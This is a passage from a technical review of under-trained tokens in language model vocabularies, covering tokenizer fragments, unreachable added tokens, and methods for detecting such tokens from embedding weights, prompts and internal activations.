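Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffold-BPE*, built a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from the Pile and counted its tokens in the same corpus, so a mismatch between datasets could not explain any rare tokens. They treat a token as a fragment, such as "zona", which occurs mostly inside "Arizona", once its own count falls below that of the next pair in line for a merge. By this rule, about 6 percent of the vocabulary, or roughly 1,900 tokens, were fragments.

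Sun and colleagues searched six tokenizers in current use. They estimated how often each token occurs by itself with the ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is the number of times the finished tokenizer produces the token in a corpus, and F₂ the number of times it produces longer tokens built from it. In the invented example, "entucky" has R = 10 / (10 + 990) = 0.01.

A low ratio alone would also catch useful word parts such as "re" and complete words such as "import", so the researchers also looked at each token's neighbours. Almost anything can follow "re", whereas " includ" goes with a few endings such as "e", "ing" and "ed". They measured this variety as entropy, which is low when the neighbouring token is easy to predict, and kept as fragments only the tokens with low entropy on at least one side. By this test, fragments made up between 4 percent (BLOOM) and 10 percent (Gemma 3) of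 the tokens written in basic Latin characters. The ranking of the six means little because the researchers used different thresholds for two kinds of tokenizer. They also estimated all the counts from one collection of English web pages rather than from each model's own training data.

Fragments are not necessarily rare in absolute terms. When Lian and colleagues replaced the fragments in their 32,000-token vocabulary with strings that occur more often by themselves, the average frequency of the affected entries rose by 76 percent, so the fragments had been, on average, a little more than half as frequent as their replacements. A few very common fragments may raise that average, but it shows that not all fragments have frequencies close to zero.

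### Tokens added by hand

Developers sometimes add tokens to a finished vocabulary, usually to make a model more efficient in a new language. The common method is to train a second tokenizer on text in that language and append any of its tokens that are missing from the old vocabulary. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) shows why many of these added tokens go unused. For example, if the old tokenizer splits "information" into "inform" and "ation", appending "infor" and "mation" does not change the split, because the old merges still apply first and have already combined the letters.

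Some added tokens are unreachable, meaning that no text ever produces them. Suppose an old tokenizer joins "a" and "b" early in its list of merges, and a second tokenizer contributes the new token "abc", which it built from "a" and "bc". The combined tokenizer turns the text "abc" into "ab" and "c". Because "bc" never forms there, the merge that should produce "abc" cannot apply.

Purason and colleagues count such tokens with Land and Bartolo's round-trip test, which they extended to partial-character tokens. Testing a token's text by itself is enough because a merge depends only on the pieces it joins. If the string does not become the token by itself, it won't do so in the middle of a sentence. One exception is that some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, first check whether a whole chunk of text is in the vocabulary and skip the merges if it is. Some of Llama 3's tokens are reachable only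 this way.

One study extended four tokenizers for 70 languages. With the common extension method, an average of 3.6 to 10.5 percent of the added tokens were unreachable through merges, and the share grew as more tokens were added.

### Models that share a tokenizer

Several groups have trained models on different data with the same tokenizer, so researchers can compare the causes of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo counted these tokens in seven such models, testing about 2 percent of each vocabulary.

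| Tokenizer | Model | Training data | Embeddings | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | The tokenizer's own corpus, the Pile | Separate | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.9B | The tokenizer's own corpus, the Pile | Separate | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Another corpus | Separate | 178 / 993 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | OpenAI's web pages | Tied | 49 / 999 |
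| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's web pages | Tied | 77 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | The Pile | Separate | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Synthetic text and selected web pages | Separate | 103 / 999 |

The clearest comparison is between Pythia and OLMo, which have the same tokenizer, almost the same number of weights, and separate input and output embeddings. Yet OLMo has nearly thirteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. A shortage of training text can't explain this, because OLMo was trained on several times as much text as Pythia. Model size doesn't seem to matter much here either, since GPT-NeoX 20B has almost three times as many weights as Pythia and about as few of these tokens. The obvious remaining difference between Pythia and OLMo is their training data.

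The pair is still not a controlled experiment, because the developers used different weight decay settings, which affect how the vector of an absent token changes during training. A change in version 0.14 of *tokenizers*, a library many developers use to run tokenizers, also complicates the comparison. A proper test would require training two otherwise identical models, one on each corpus.

The models that use GPT-2's tokenizer are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-2 has fewer confirmed under-trained tokens than GPT-J or Phi-2, as expected if the origin of the data matters. But GPT-2 also has tied embeddings and is older, and its medium version is much smaller. Size alone may account for some differences, since GPT-2 XL has 28 more confirmed tokens than GPT-2 Medium with the same vocabulary and data.

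Phi-2 and GPT-J both have separate input and output embeddings, so this doesn't confound a comparison between them. Phi-2's partly synthetic data is probably less like OpenAI's web pages than the Pile is, yet Phi-2 has only about half as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-J. The degree of mismatch therefore doesn't predict the count by itself. The amount of training and the training settings may matter as much, and nobody has measured how much the corpora differ.

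### Mismatch against fragments and vocabulary size

Land and Bartolo attribute under-trained tokens to the disconnect between creating a tokenizer and training a model. This does not explain all the tokens they found. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the same corpus as their tokenizer, yet they still have a few confirmed under-trained tokens, including "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are evidently fragments of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit".

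But fragments far outnumber confirmed under-trained tokens. Sun and colleagues found 4,342 fragments in GPT-NeoX's vocabulary, or 9 percent of the tokens they examined. Pythia uses the same vocabulary and has only 14 confirmed under-trained tokens, so at most about one fragment in 300 is confirmed as under-trained. Land and Bartolo's preselection of suspicious tokens probably doesn't explain the low count, since it missed very few under-trained tokens in OLMo.

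Most fragments avoid being under-trained because the training corpus is so large. If a model trains on 500 times as much text as its tokenizer did, and the text is of the same kind, the 10 leftover occurrences of "entucky" become 5,000. That should be plenty, since a few dozen seem to have been enough for " volunte" in GPT-2. At this scale, only a fragment that almost never occurs by itself remains under-trained.

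BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so a larger vocabulary includes rarer strings. Vocabulary size alone should still leave few tokens untrained in a large model, as long as the tokenizer corpus resembles the training corpus. Suppose the last merge joins a pair that occurs 1,000 times. Every earlier merge joined a pair at least as frequent, so any merged token that later merges did not absorb also occurs at least 1,000 times in the tokenizer corpus. In a similar training corpus 500 times the size, that token would occur at least about 500,000 times.

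The balance is different in smaller training runs. The translation models in *BPE Gets Picky* were trained on roughly one to four million sentence pairs, with vocabularies built from the same text. In an English vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, most of the fragments had short input vectors, which are typical of rare tokens. Chizhov and colleagues expect the problem to depend on vocabulary size relative to the amount of training data.

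*MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, suggests that the last BPE merges in particular produce under-trained tokens. The study compared two tokenizers that were built from the same corpus and shared the first 90 percent of their vocabularies. One filled the remaining 10 percent by ordinary BPE and the other with multi-word expressions. In models with about a billion weights, the ordinary version led to far more tokens whose vectors resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. The study did not use prompts to confirm that these tokens were under-trained.

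In large models, the best-supported cause of tokens that fail completely is a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. If the 14 confirmed tokens in Pythia show what GPT-NeoX's vocabulary produces on matching data, different data accounts for most of the other 164 in OLMo. Fragments and single-source strings are most at risk when the data changes, because they occur only in a few misspellings or on one website. Fragments may also cause many milder errors that Land and Bartolo's strict test doesn't count, since a model can learn to repeat a token without learning to process it as well as a common word.

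## Detecting under-trained tokens from a model's weights

A short program can read an open model's embedding tables and, without running the model, rank all the tokens by how little training they seem to have had. This works because training changes the vector of a token absent from the data in a predictable way. The test is quicker than asking the model to repeat every token, which takes hours, and more specific, because a model can fail to repeat a token for many reasons besides missing data. Land and Bartolo call a number that produces such a ranking an indicator.

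### Absent tokens drift in the same direction

The indicator for output embeddings follows from the prediction error, which is −log p_c if token *c* came next in the text. Inserting the formula for the probabilities gives

L = −v_c · h + log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · h).

The derivative of L shows how the output embedding vₖ of any token *k* affects this error. The second term contributes pₖh for every token. The first term contributes −h, but only for the token that came next. With yₖ equal to 1 for that token and 0 for all others, the derivative is

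∂L/∂vₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) h.

Training moves each vector a small step η against its derivative. For a token that never occurs, yₖ is 0 at every step *t*, so its total change is

Δvₖ = −η Σₜ pₖ(t) h(t).

The vectors h in this sum are the same for every absent token, and only the probabilities differ. Since nothing in the data distinguishes one absent token from another, these probabilities soon become similar, and so do the sums. Real training programs rescale the steps and apply weight decay, so the formula does not give the exact distance a vector travels, but the absent tokens' vectors still move in a shared direction.

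The pushes accumulate because the vectors h have a common component. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel out. Land and Bartolo describe the drift as a movement away from the mean of these vectors. They suggest that a trained model in effect adds a constant vector to every h, and that the output embeddings of tokens that are never the correct next token point in the opposite direction. Such tokens then receive a very low score whatever the text is about.

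For example, suppose that vectors have only two numbers and h averages (1, 0). Two absent tokens start at (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.2), which point in opposite directions. If training pushes both by −2 times the average, they end at (−1.9, 0.2) and (−2.1, −0.2). The cosine of the angle between them rises from −1 to 0.98.

GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against every token, regardless of the input (McCormick, 2025). The bias is most positive for words like "the" and "and", and most negative for very rare tokens such as "RandomRedditor" and "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that GPT-2's longer output embeddings tend to have more negative dot products with a constant vector that the model's last normalization step adds to every h. Many of the longest embeddings belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

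### Absent input embeddings shrink

In a model with separate embeddings, only weight decay changes the input embedding of an absent token. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, each step multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps its length is

‖e_T‖ = ‖e₀‖ (1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ ‖e₀‖ exp(−ηλT).

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, the exponent is 0.0003 × 0.1 × 500,000 = 15. This multiplies the vector's length by e⁻¹⁵, so a length of 1 becomes about 0.0000003. A token that occurs regularly receives corrections that offset the decay, so its vector keeps a normal length.

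Decay also makes a vector's final length depend on when its token occurred. Suppose a token's vector has a length of 1 halfway through this run, and the token never occurs again. Decay over the second half multiplies the length by e^-7.5, which leaves it at about 0.0006. Developers usually shuffle their data within a training stage, which limits this effect, but a token that occurs only in an early stage can look rarer than it was.

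Real learning rates rise at the start of training and fall later, so the exact formula is the product of the factors 1 − ηₜλ over all steps. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open relative of OLMo. They calculated a total exponent of 26 to 27 from the model's training schedule. The finished model has 251 input embeddings with almost no length. Of these, 250 have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, which corresponds to an exponent of about 26.3.

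The researchers also counted how often each token occurred in a 364-million-token sample of OLMoE's training corpus. None of the 251 tokens occurred in it, and every token that did occur had a vector between 0.11 and 0.60 long. The sample is only about one 14,000th of what the model trained on, so the zero counts alone are weak evidence. The vector lengths are much stronger evidence, because a correction at any point after the early part of training would have left a token's vector visibly longer than the others. One of the 251 vectors is almost 200,000 times as long as the other 250, and its token may have received such a correction.

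### Ranking the vocabulary

Land and Bartolo's procedure uses both effects:

1. A program removes partial-character and unreachable tokens from the list.
2. The researcher chooses some reference tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training. These can be placeholders that the developers reserved and never used, bytes that UTF-8 does not use, or extra rows at the end of the embedding table that correspond to no token at all.
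3. The program averages the output embeddings of the reference tokens. For *n* reference tokens, the average is u = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n.
4. It calculates the cosine distance between this average and the output embedding of every other token: d(vₖ, u) = 1 − (vₖ · u) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖u‖).
5. It sorts the tokens by this distance and passes the closest 2 percent on to verification, in which prompts check whether the model can produce them.

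If the model has separate embeddings, the program can skip steps 2 to 4 and sort the tokens by the length of their input embeddings, shortest first. This needs no reference tokens, and Land and Bartolo expect it to be the more sensitive measure.

A cosine distance of 0 means that a token's output embedding points in the same direction as the reference average, 1 means that the directions are unrelated, and 2 means that they are opposite. In the two-number example, the two absent tokens can serve as references. The average of (−1.9, 0.2) and (−2.1, −0.2) is u = (−2, 0). For a token at (−0.6, 0.8), the product with u is (−0.6) × (−2) + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2. The two vectors have lengths of 1 and 2, so the cosine is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. Two further invented tokens show the range:

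| Token | Output embedding | Cosine | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover fragment | (−1.6, 0.3) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Rare word | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Common word | (1.5, 2.0) | −0.60 | 1.60 |

The fragment ranks first, although it is not in exactly the same place as the references. Cosine distance ignores a vector's length, so only the direction of an absent token's drift matters.

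Land and Bartolo also tried more complicated versions of the indicator. They had noticed that all the embeddings in Google's Gemma models are very similar. A component that all output embeddings share doesn't affect predictions, because it adds the same amount to every score, but it could hide the differences that the indicator relies on. One variant therefore subtracts the mean of all embeddings first, and another removes the direction in which they vary most. A third replaces the cosine with the straight-line distance to the reference average.

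None of these is consistently better. In GPT-2 Medium, all four versions led to 49 confirmed tokens. In Gemma 2B, the plain cosine distance led to 3,161, and the variants led to between 2,889 and 3,310. In OLMo v1.7, the four versions led to 177 to 179, and the length of the input embeddings led to 175. This is probably why Land and Bartolo report 175 confirmed tokens for that model in one place and 178 in another.

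Needing reference tokens is mainly a problem for models with tied embeddings, where the length of the input embedding doesn't reveal which tokens are under-trained. Someone has to pick suitable reference tokens from the vocabulary by hand. A developer training a new model can avoid this by adding dummy tokens, as *MUTANT* describes for its comparison of Indian-language tokenizers. The study used the dummy tokens' average embedding as the reference and counted how many of the nearest 10 to 400 tokens came from the last tenth of the vocabulary.

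### Comparing the ranking with real token counts

OLMo v1.7 is one of the few models for which researchers can check indicators of under-training against how often each token occurred in the training data. Land and Bartolo obtained the token counts for the model's first pass through that data and plotted them against every indicator. The indicators followed the counts closely across ten orders of magnitude, from tokens that hardly occurred to some that occurred billions of times. In a model like this one, researchers can therefore use the length of a token's input embedding to make a rough estimate of how often the token occurred, as well as to help identify the rarest tokens.

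A token's ID number gives a much cruder estimate of its frequency, without using any weights, because BPE learns the most frequent merges first. *Measuring Affinity* compares GPT-2's token IDs with counts in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText and finds a rank correlation of −0.725.

The ranking also predicts the model's behaviour. When Land and Bartolo ran their prompts on all suitable tokens in OLMo v1.7, the top 2 percent of the ranking contained 175 of the 191 tokens confirmed as under-trained, or 92 percent. About one in six tokens in this top group was confirmed, compared with one in 3,000 among the rest. Every token at the very top of the ranking was confirmed.

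OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case, however. Its developers applied weight decay to the input embeddings, and it has so few under-trained tokens that a 2 percent cutoff includes far more tokens than it needs to. In Qwen1.5 32B, an older model from Alibaba, the prompts confirmed that 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested, or 83 percent, were under-trained. In Gemma 2B, the figure was 62 percent. When most tokens above the cutoff are under-trained, many below it probably are too, so the counts for these models are best read as minimums.

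### Settings that weaken the signal

Whether the length of an input embedding means anything depends on how the developers applied weight decay, which they often don't document well.

| Weight decay | Examples | Input embedding of an absent token | Usable indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all embeddings | OLMo v1.7, OLMoE | Shrinks towards zero | Length of the input embedding |
| Only on tokens in use | GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Keeps its starting value | Length, with less contrast |
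| None on embeddings | OLMo v1 | Keeps its starting value | Direction of the output embedding |
| Any, with tied embeddings | GPT-2, Gemma | Moves as a wrong answer | Direction of the output embedding |

The training program for GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied weight decay only to the weights it used in a given step, so the vectors of absent tokens never shrank. Those vectors started out short, though, and most trained vectors grew longer, so Land and Bartolo still found short length to be a good predictor of under-trained tokens. Length did not work for OLMo v1, and they had to use the output embeddings instead. OLMo 2 also exempts its embeddings from decay, according to Liu and colleagues, so the same caution about length applies to it.

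A good indicator and a prompt test can disagree, and sometimes the prompt test is wrong. AI21's Jamba model has 1,543 special tokens, and its weights suggest that training used only one of them, the marker for the start of a text. Yet in the prompt tests the model gave this marker a probability of only about one in 100 million, because the marker had often appeared in its training input but the model had never had to predict it. A prompt test alone would have wrongly classed the marker as under-trained.

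Examining the weights can also identify untrained tokens that ordinary prompts cannot test. Cohere's Command R has over 1,400 emoji tokens that its developers added by hand and that its tokenizer never produces, and their embeddings clearly look untrained. In GPT-2, the indicators suggest that nearly all control characters are untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. Land and Bartolo take this as a sign that OpenAI may have cleaned the training text differently from the text that users later typed.

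### Closeness to the average of all embeddings

The first reports of glitch tokens used a simpler measure, the distance between a token's vector and the average of all vectors in the vocabulary. The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, published for three models show why it does not work in general:

| Model | Embeddings | Mean distance from the average | Distances of some odd tokens |
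|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Separate | 1.00 | " attRot" 0.06, " SolidGoldMagikarp" 0.06 |
| GPT-2 small | Tied | 3.39 | " TheNitrome" 1.54, "natureconservancy" 5.12 |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 1.84 | " TheNitrome" 3.32, " RandomRedditor" 3.33 |

In GPT-J, the odd tokens are about sixteen times closer to the average embedding than a typical token is. In GPT-2 XL, the closest tokens are everyday ones such as " It" and " That". GPT-2 small has odd tokens at both extremes, with " TheNitrome" among the closest to the average and "natureconservancy" and "inventoryQuantity" among the farthest.

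A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post gave the likely explanation for GPT-2. Because its embeddings are tied, training pushes the vector of a token absent from the training data in a particular direction, not necessarily towards the average.

GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, and the old measure, distance from the average embedding, probably works there because it is almost the same as measuring an embedding's length. If the input embeddings of absent tokens have shrunk to nearly zero, their distances from the average must all be about the length of the average vector. This fits the data, in which the tokens closest to the average all lie at almost the same distance from it.

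The geometry also explains why Rumbelow and Watkins found these same few tokens near the centres of so many clusters. Vectors with thousands of numbers tend to be almost at right angles to each other, so if most tokens lie at a distance of 1 from the average, two typical tokens are about √2, or 1.41, apart. A token at the average is only 1 away from each of them, which makes it closer to a typical token than most other tokens are. Commenters identified this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data that is not specific to language models.

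The LessWrong post *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* gives a geometric reason why a model might be unable to write such tokens. Suppose a token's output embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, for example v₀ = 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂. Its score is then the same average of their scores: v₀ · h = 0.5(v₁ · h) + 0.5(v₂ · h). An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so another token always scores at least as high. At temperature 0, the model would practically never choose the token, whatever the text. The argument is sound for any output embedding inside the cloud formed by the others.

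To test whether the odd tokens lie inside it, the post's author drew 3 million random directions and recorded which GPT-J token scored highest in each. About 510 of the 50,257 tokens never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 that Rumbelow and Watkins had judged truly weird. In a control test with random vectors in place of GPT-J's embeddings, every vector scored highest at least 16 times. But 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks that GPT-J can certainly write, also never scored highest.

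It is also unclear which vectors the experiment used. The argument concerns output embeddings, which GPT-J keeps in a separate table from its input embeddings. The most frequent winners included "gif" and "kids", which are also among the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found farthest from the average. Both analyses therefore probably used the same table, in which the odd tokens have the tiny vectors typical of untrained input embeddings. A vector close to zero scores close to zero in every direction, so thousands of longer vectors score higher. If the experiment did use input embeddings, it found short input embeddings again and provides little evidence about what GPT-J can write.

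### Searching for clusters

Li and colleagues developed GlitchHunter, a method that needs neither reference tokens nor any assumption about weight decay. It relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together among a model's embeddings. The program links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, and divides this network into many small groups using Leiden, a standard clustering algorithm. It then tests 5 percent of the tokens in each group with the repetition prompt and keeps only the groups whose sample contains glitch tokens. It builds a new network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until a round removes nothing, then classifies every remaining token as a glitch token.

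The researchers tested GlitchHunter on eight open models and compared its results with a search of each full vocabulary. As a baseline, they divided the embeddings into 50 clusters with k-means and labeled all tokens in the cluster nearest to the average embedding as glitch tokens.

| Method | Precision: share of its finds that are glitch tokens | Recall: share of all glitch tokens that it finds |
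|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 99.4% | 63.2% |
| Cluster nearest to the average | 30.1% | 24.4% |
| Random half of the vocabulary | 3.2% | 39.3% |

This is the most direct test of whether closeness to the average identifies glitch tokens, and the method performed poorly. Seven in ten tokens in the cluster nearest the average were normal, and three quarters of the glitch tokens were outside it.

GlitchHunter needed 0.54 million tokens of model input and output per model, 73 percent less than the 2.03 million for a full search. Li and colleagues report that it took 80 percent less time, but their times for individual models average 83 minutes, against 365 for a full search, a reduction of 77 percent. More seriously, a random half of a vocabulary should contain about half of its glitch tokens, yet the table reports a recall of only 39 percent. The evaluation must differ from its description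 in some way, so the other recall figures may also be wrong.

Even if its reported results are taken at face value, GlitchHunter missed more than a third of the glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo's ranking missed 8 percent of its targets in OLMo. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues' broader definition includes some common tokens that presumably have well-trained vectors, which embedding-based methods can't be expected to find. Land and Bartolo's method also needs less compute, since it tests 2 percent of the vocabulary once. GlitchHunter's advantage is that it could work on a tied model without known unused tokens.

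### Open-weight models in 2026

The largest recent application of the length indicator is a November 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues. They searched the embedding tables of 291 open-weight models for tokens whose input embedding has a length below one millionth, when ordinary tokens have lengths near 1. To exclude padding and unreachable entries, they counted a token only if the tokenizer produced it from text, either alone or within a short phrase. They found at least one such token in 67 models.

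| Type of model | Tied embeddings | Separate embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0 of 80 | 47 of 152 (31%) |
| Gated and hybrid models | 0 of 21 | 20 of 38 (53%) |

Gated models, such as Mamba, replace some or all of a transformer's attention (the step that brings in information from earlier tokens) with a running summary of the text.

As the theory predicts, none of the 101 tied models has a near-zero vector. The survey can still miss under-trained tokens in tied models. Gemma 2B is tied and has thousands, but the corrections to wrong answers keep their vectors at a normal length. The survey also misses untrained tokens in models whose developers exempted the embeddings from decay. The percentages depend on which models the researchers chose, since fine-tuned versions inherit these vectors from their base models and count separately.

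Many of the affected tokens are strings that a user could easily type. They include parts of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models, Mongolian words in Falcon-H1, code fragments with Windows line endings in Mamba-Codestral, and the markers between chat turns in Kimi-Linear-48B-Base. Liu and colleagues also checked the output embeddings of 979 near-zero tokens. For 92 percent of these tokens, the output embedding was at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median, so a search for short output embeddings would have missed most of them.

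Near-zero vectors can disrupt later training, so developers have a practical reason to look for them. Each layer of these models first rescales a token's vector to a standard size, dividing it by its current size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a near-zero vector, the constant is most of that sum, and the layer multiplies the training corrections that pass back through it by up to 1,000. In a transformer, attention in the first layer adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector quickly reaches a normal size. A near-zero token at the start of the input doesn't get this increase because no tokens come before it.

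In many gated models, the current token's vector controls how much of the earlier text gets through. If that vector is near zero, almost nothing gets through, so the vector stays tiny for many layers, and ten layers are enough to multiply the corrections by 10³⁰. Training programs normally limit large corrections by summing their squares and scaling them all down if the sum is too high. The usual 32-bit format can't hold the square of a number above about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, so the sum becomes infinite. The program then divides every correction by infinity, which gives zero, and the model learns nothing from that batch.

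No error message appears when this happens. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, the program discarded the corrections from about 20 percent of the steps. The near-zero vectors didn't change, so the same tokens caused the failure again each time they occurred.

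## Detecting under-trained tokens by prompting and by reading internal activity

A ranking computed from the weights has no natural cutoff between tokens the model cannot use and tokens that are merely rare, because neither the length nor the direction of a vector separates the two. Land and Bartolo therefore run the model on the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious vectors. In a typical model, this confirms that between 5 and 50 percent of them are under-trained. The check also guards against errors in the ranking.

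### Three prompts and a 1 percent threshold

Land and Bartolo call the check verification. It uses three prompts that make the candidate token very likely to come next for almost any normal token. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives nineteen examples with the candidate as both input and output, and then gives the candidate as input again. The second describes an assistant that gives identical answers to identical questions. In the example, the assistant's reply begins with the made-up word "edslfkj" and says that it knows of no meaning for it. The prompt then asks what the candidate means. The third describes a phrase that repeats indefinitely and gives several copies of the candidate.

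The model continues each prompt by three tokens at temperature 0, and the program records the candidate's probability at each of the three positions. One position would not be enough, because a model may write a space or a quotation mark first. The result is the highest of the nine probabilities:

m(t) = max pᵢⱼ(t), for prompts i = 1, 2, 3 and positions j = 1, 2, 3.

Land and Bartolo confirm a token as under-trained if m(t), the highest of its probabilities, is below 0.01. Suppose eight of a token's probabilities are below 0.002 and the ninth is 0.03. Then m(t) is 0.03 and they don't confirm the token, although the model would hardly ever write it.

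The prompts also use different quotation marks and spacing. A model may answer with "low" when the candidate is " low", or a quotation mark may merge with punctuation at the start of the candidate. If all three prompts had the same punctuation, one such quirk could make a normal token look under-trained.

To pass the test, a model has to both recognise the token in its input and write it. This causes some false alarms, including the start-of-text markers described earlier. Some models also prefer English so strongly that they always answer a foreign word with its English translation. The word's token then fails the test, although the model has evidently understood it. In both cases, Land and Bartolo consider the weights a better guide than the prompts.

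More often, the test passes tokens that the model handles badly. Its nineteen examples make copying much easier than it would be in an ordinary request, and a token needs a probability of only 1 percent to pass. If a model gives "ysics" a probability of 30 percent and "physics" 40 percent, it writes "physics" every time at temperature 0, yet "ysics" still passes. Land and Bartolo deliberately set strict criteria for flagging a token, to find those that fail most reliably, and they acknowledge that some tokens that pass can still cause errors.

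Models with the same tokenizer can have very different numbers of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 in Gemma 2B but only 800 in Gemma 7B, out of 5,117 tested in each. Cohere's Command R has 306 confirmed tokens, and the larger Command R+ has 75. The larger models may have been trained on more text, or they may be better at copying tokens that rarely appeared in training. Larger models don't always have fewer, since Llama 2 has 20 confirmed tokens in its 7B version and 32 in its 70B version.

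### Differences in attention and intermediate values

Verification checks only the model's output, but Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) also examined its internal activity in *GlitchProber*. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, using a single prompt at temperature 0, and it failed on 6,425. They then recorded the model's internal values for these glitch tokens and for an equally large random sample of tokens it had repeated correctly.

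Each layer of a transformer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In attention, several units called heads each give every token so far a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much information the current position takes from that token. The MLP processes each position separately. In the models Zhang and colleagues studied, it computes two lists of numbers, which they call the gate and the data, and multiplies them item by item. If the gate is (0, 0.9) and the data is (5, 2), the product is (0, 1.8), so the gate blocks the first number and lets most of the second through.

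In some of Llama 2's attention heads, the weights for normal tokens clustered at low values, while those for glitch tokens were spread out irregularly. When the researchers reduced the MLP values to two dimensions and plotted them, the normal tokens formed a dense cluster and the glitch tokens scattered widely. In an example from Qwen-7B-Chat, most attention weights were between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

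The researchers also measured the difference layer by layer with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one group's values would have to shift to match the other's. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the distances were largest from roughly layer 19 onward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disturbance starts small and grows as it passes through the network.

That conclusion is less certain for the MLP values, since the distance depends on their scale and can grow simply because later layers produce larger values. Attention weights don't have this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1. The comparison group is a bigger problem. A fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary failed the repetition prompt, and these tokens probably include more foreign words, symbols and partial characters than a random sample of successful ones. Some of the internal differences may therefore reflect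 the type of token rather than a lack of training. The study did not compare trained and under-trained tokens of the same type, which would separate the two explanations.

### Training a classifier on the internal values

GlitchProber, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built on these observations, works in four steps:

1. It draws a random 10 percent of the vocabulary and asks the model to repeat each token, which labels the token as normal or as a glitch token.
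2. It records the attention weights and MLP values for these tokens in selected later layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2). Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, compresses each token's record to 75 numbers.
3. It trains a support vector machine on the labelled records. This is a simple classifier that places a boundary between two groups with as wide a margin as possible.
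4. It records the same values for every remaining token and applies the classifier. If the classifier flags a token, the program asks the model to repeat it and keeps it on the list only if the model fails.

The five test models needed between 83 and 131 gigabytes of memory with the compression in step 2, but without it the experiment exceeded the 250 gigabytes on the researchers' server.

The headline result is an average F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision P, the share of a method's finds that are correct, with recall R, the share of all targets that it finds:

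F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Zhang and colleagues also give more detailed results for a 10 percent sample, with a precision of 100 percent, a recall of 64.5 percent and an F1 score of only 0.78. They don't explain the difference, but a larger sample may account for it, because sampling 30 percent of Llama 2's vocabulary raised that model's F1 score from 0.82 to 0.85.

The precision is perfect by design. The study defines a glitch token as one that the model fails to repeat, and step 4 removes every token that the model can repeat, so no false positives can remain. Without this final check, the average F1 score fell to about 0.52. Based on the five models' scores, roughly half to 70 percent of the tokens that the classifier flagged were normal. The internal values therefore contain some information about which tokens will fail, but far too little to replace the prompt.

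GlitchProber took about 87 minutes per model on average, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter, the clustering method described above, and 1,610 for testing every token. The full test was slower than necessary because it also included tasks such as spelling and counting letters, and the model wrote about twenty tokens for each vocabulary entry. A repetition test can instead supply the beginning of the answer and check only the next token, which takes a single pass through the model. GlitchProber already needs a pass for every token to record the internal values, so the faster test would use about the same amount of computation and show directly whether the model can repeat each token.

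### Searching where the model is uncertain

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, use this kind of one-pass test and add a way of choosing which tokens to try first. They expect a model to be unsure what to write when it has to repeat a token it barely knows. Their prompt, h(t), asks the model to repeat token t and supplies the start of its answer up to the opening quotation mark, so a normal token should come next with high probability. They measure the uncertainty as the entropy of the prediction, with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary:

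H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v | h(t)) log p(v | h(t)).

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Suppose only four tokens are possible. If the model gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 (with natural logarithms). If it gives each of them 0.25, the entropy is 1.39.

Calculating H(t) for the whole vocabulary would be as much work as testing every token. GlitchMiner therefore calculates it exactly for one token, the pivot c, and estimates it for the tokens whose embeddings are nearest. The estimate uses the gradient, which describes how quickly the entropy changes with each number in the pivot's embedding e_c:

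Ĥ(t) = H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c).

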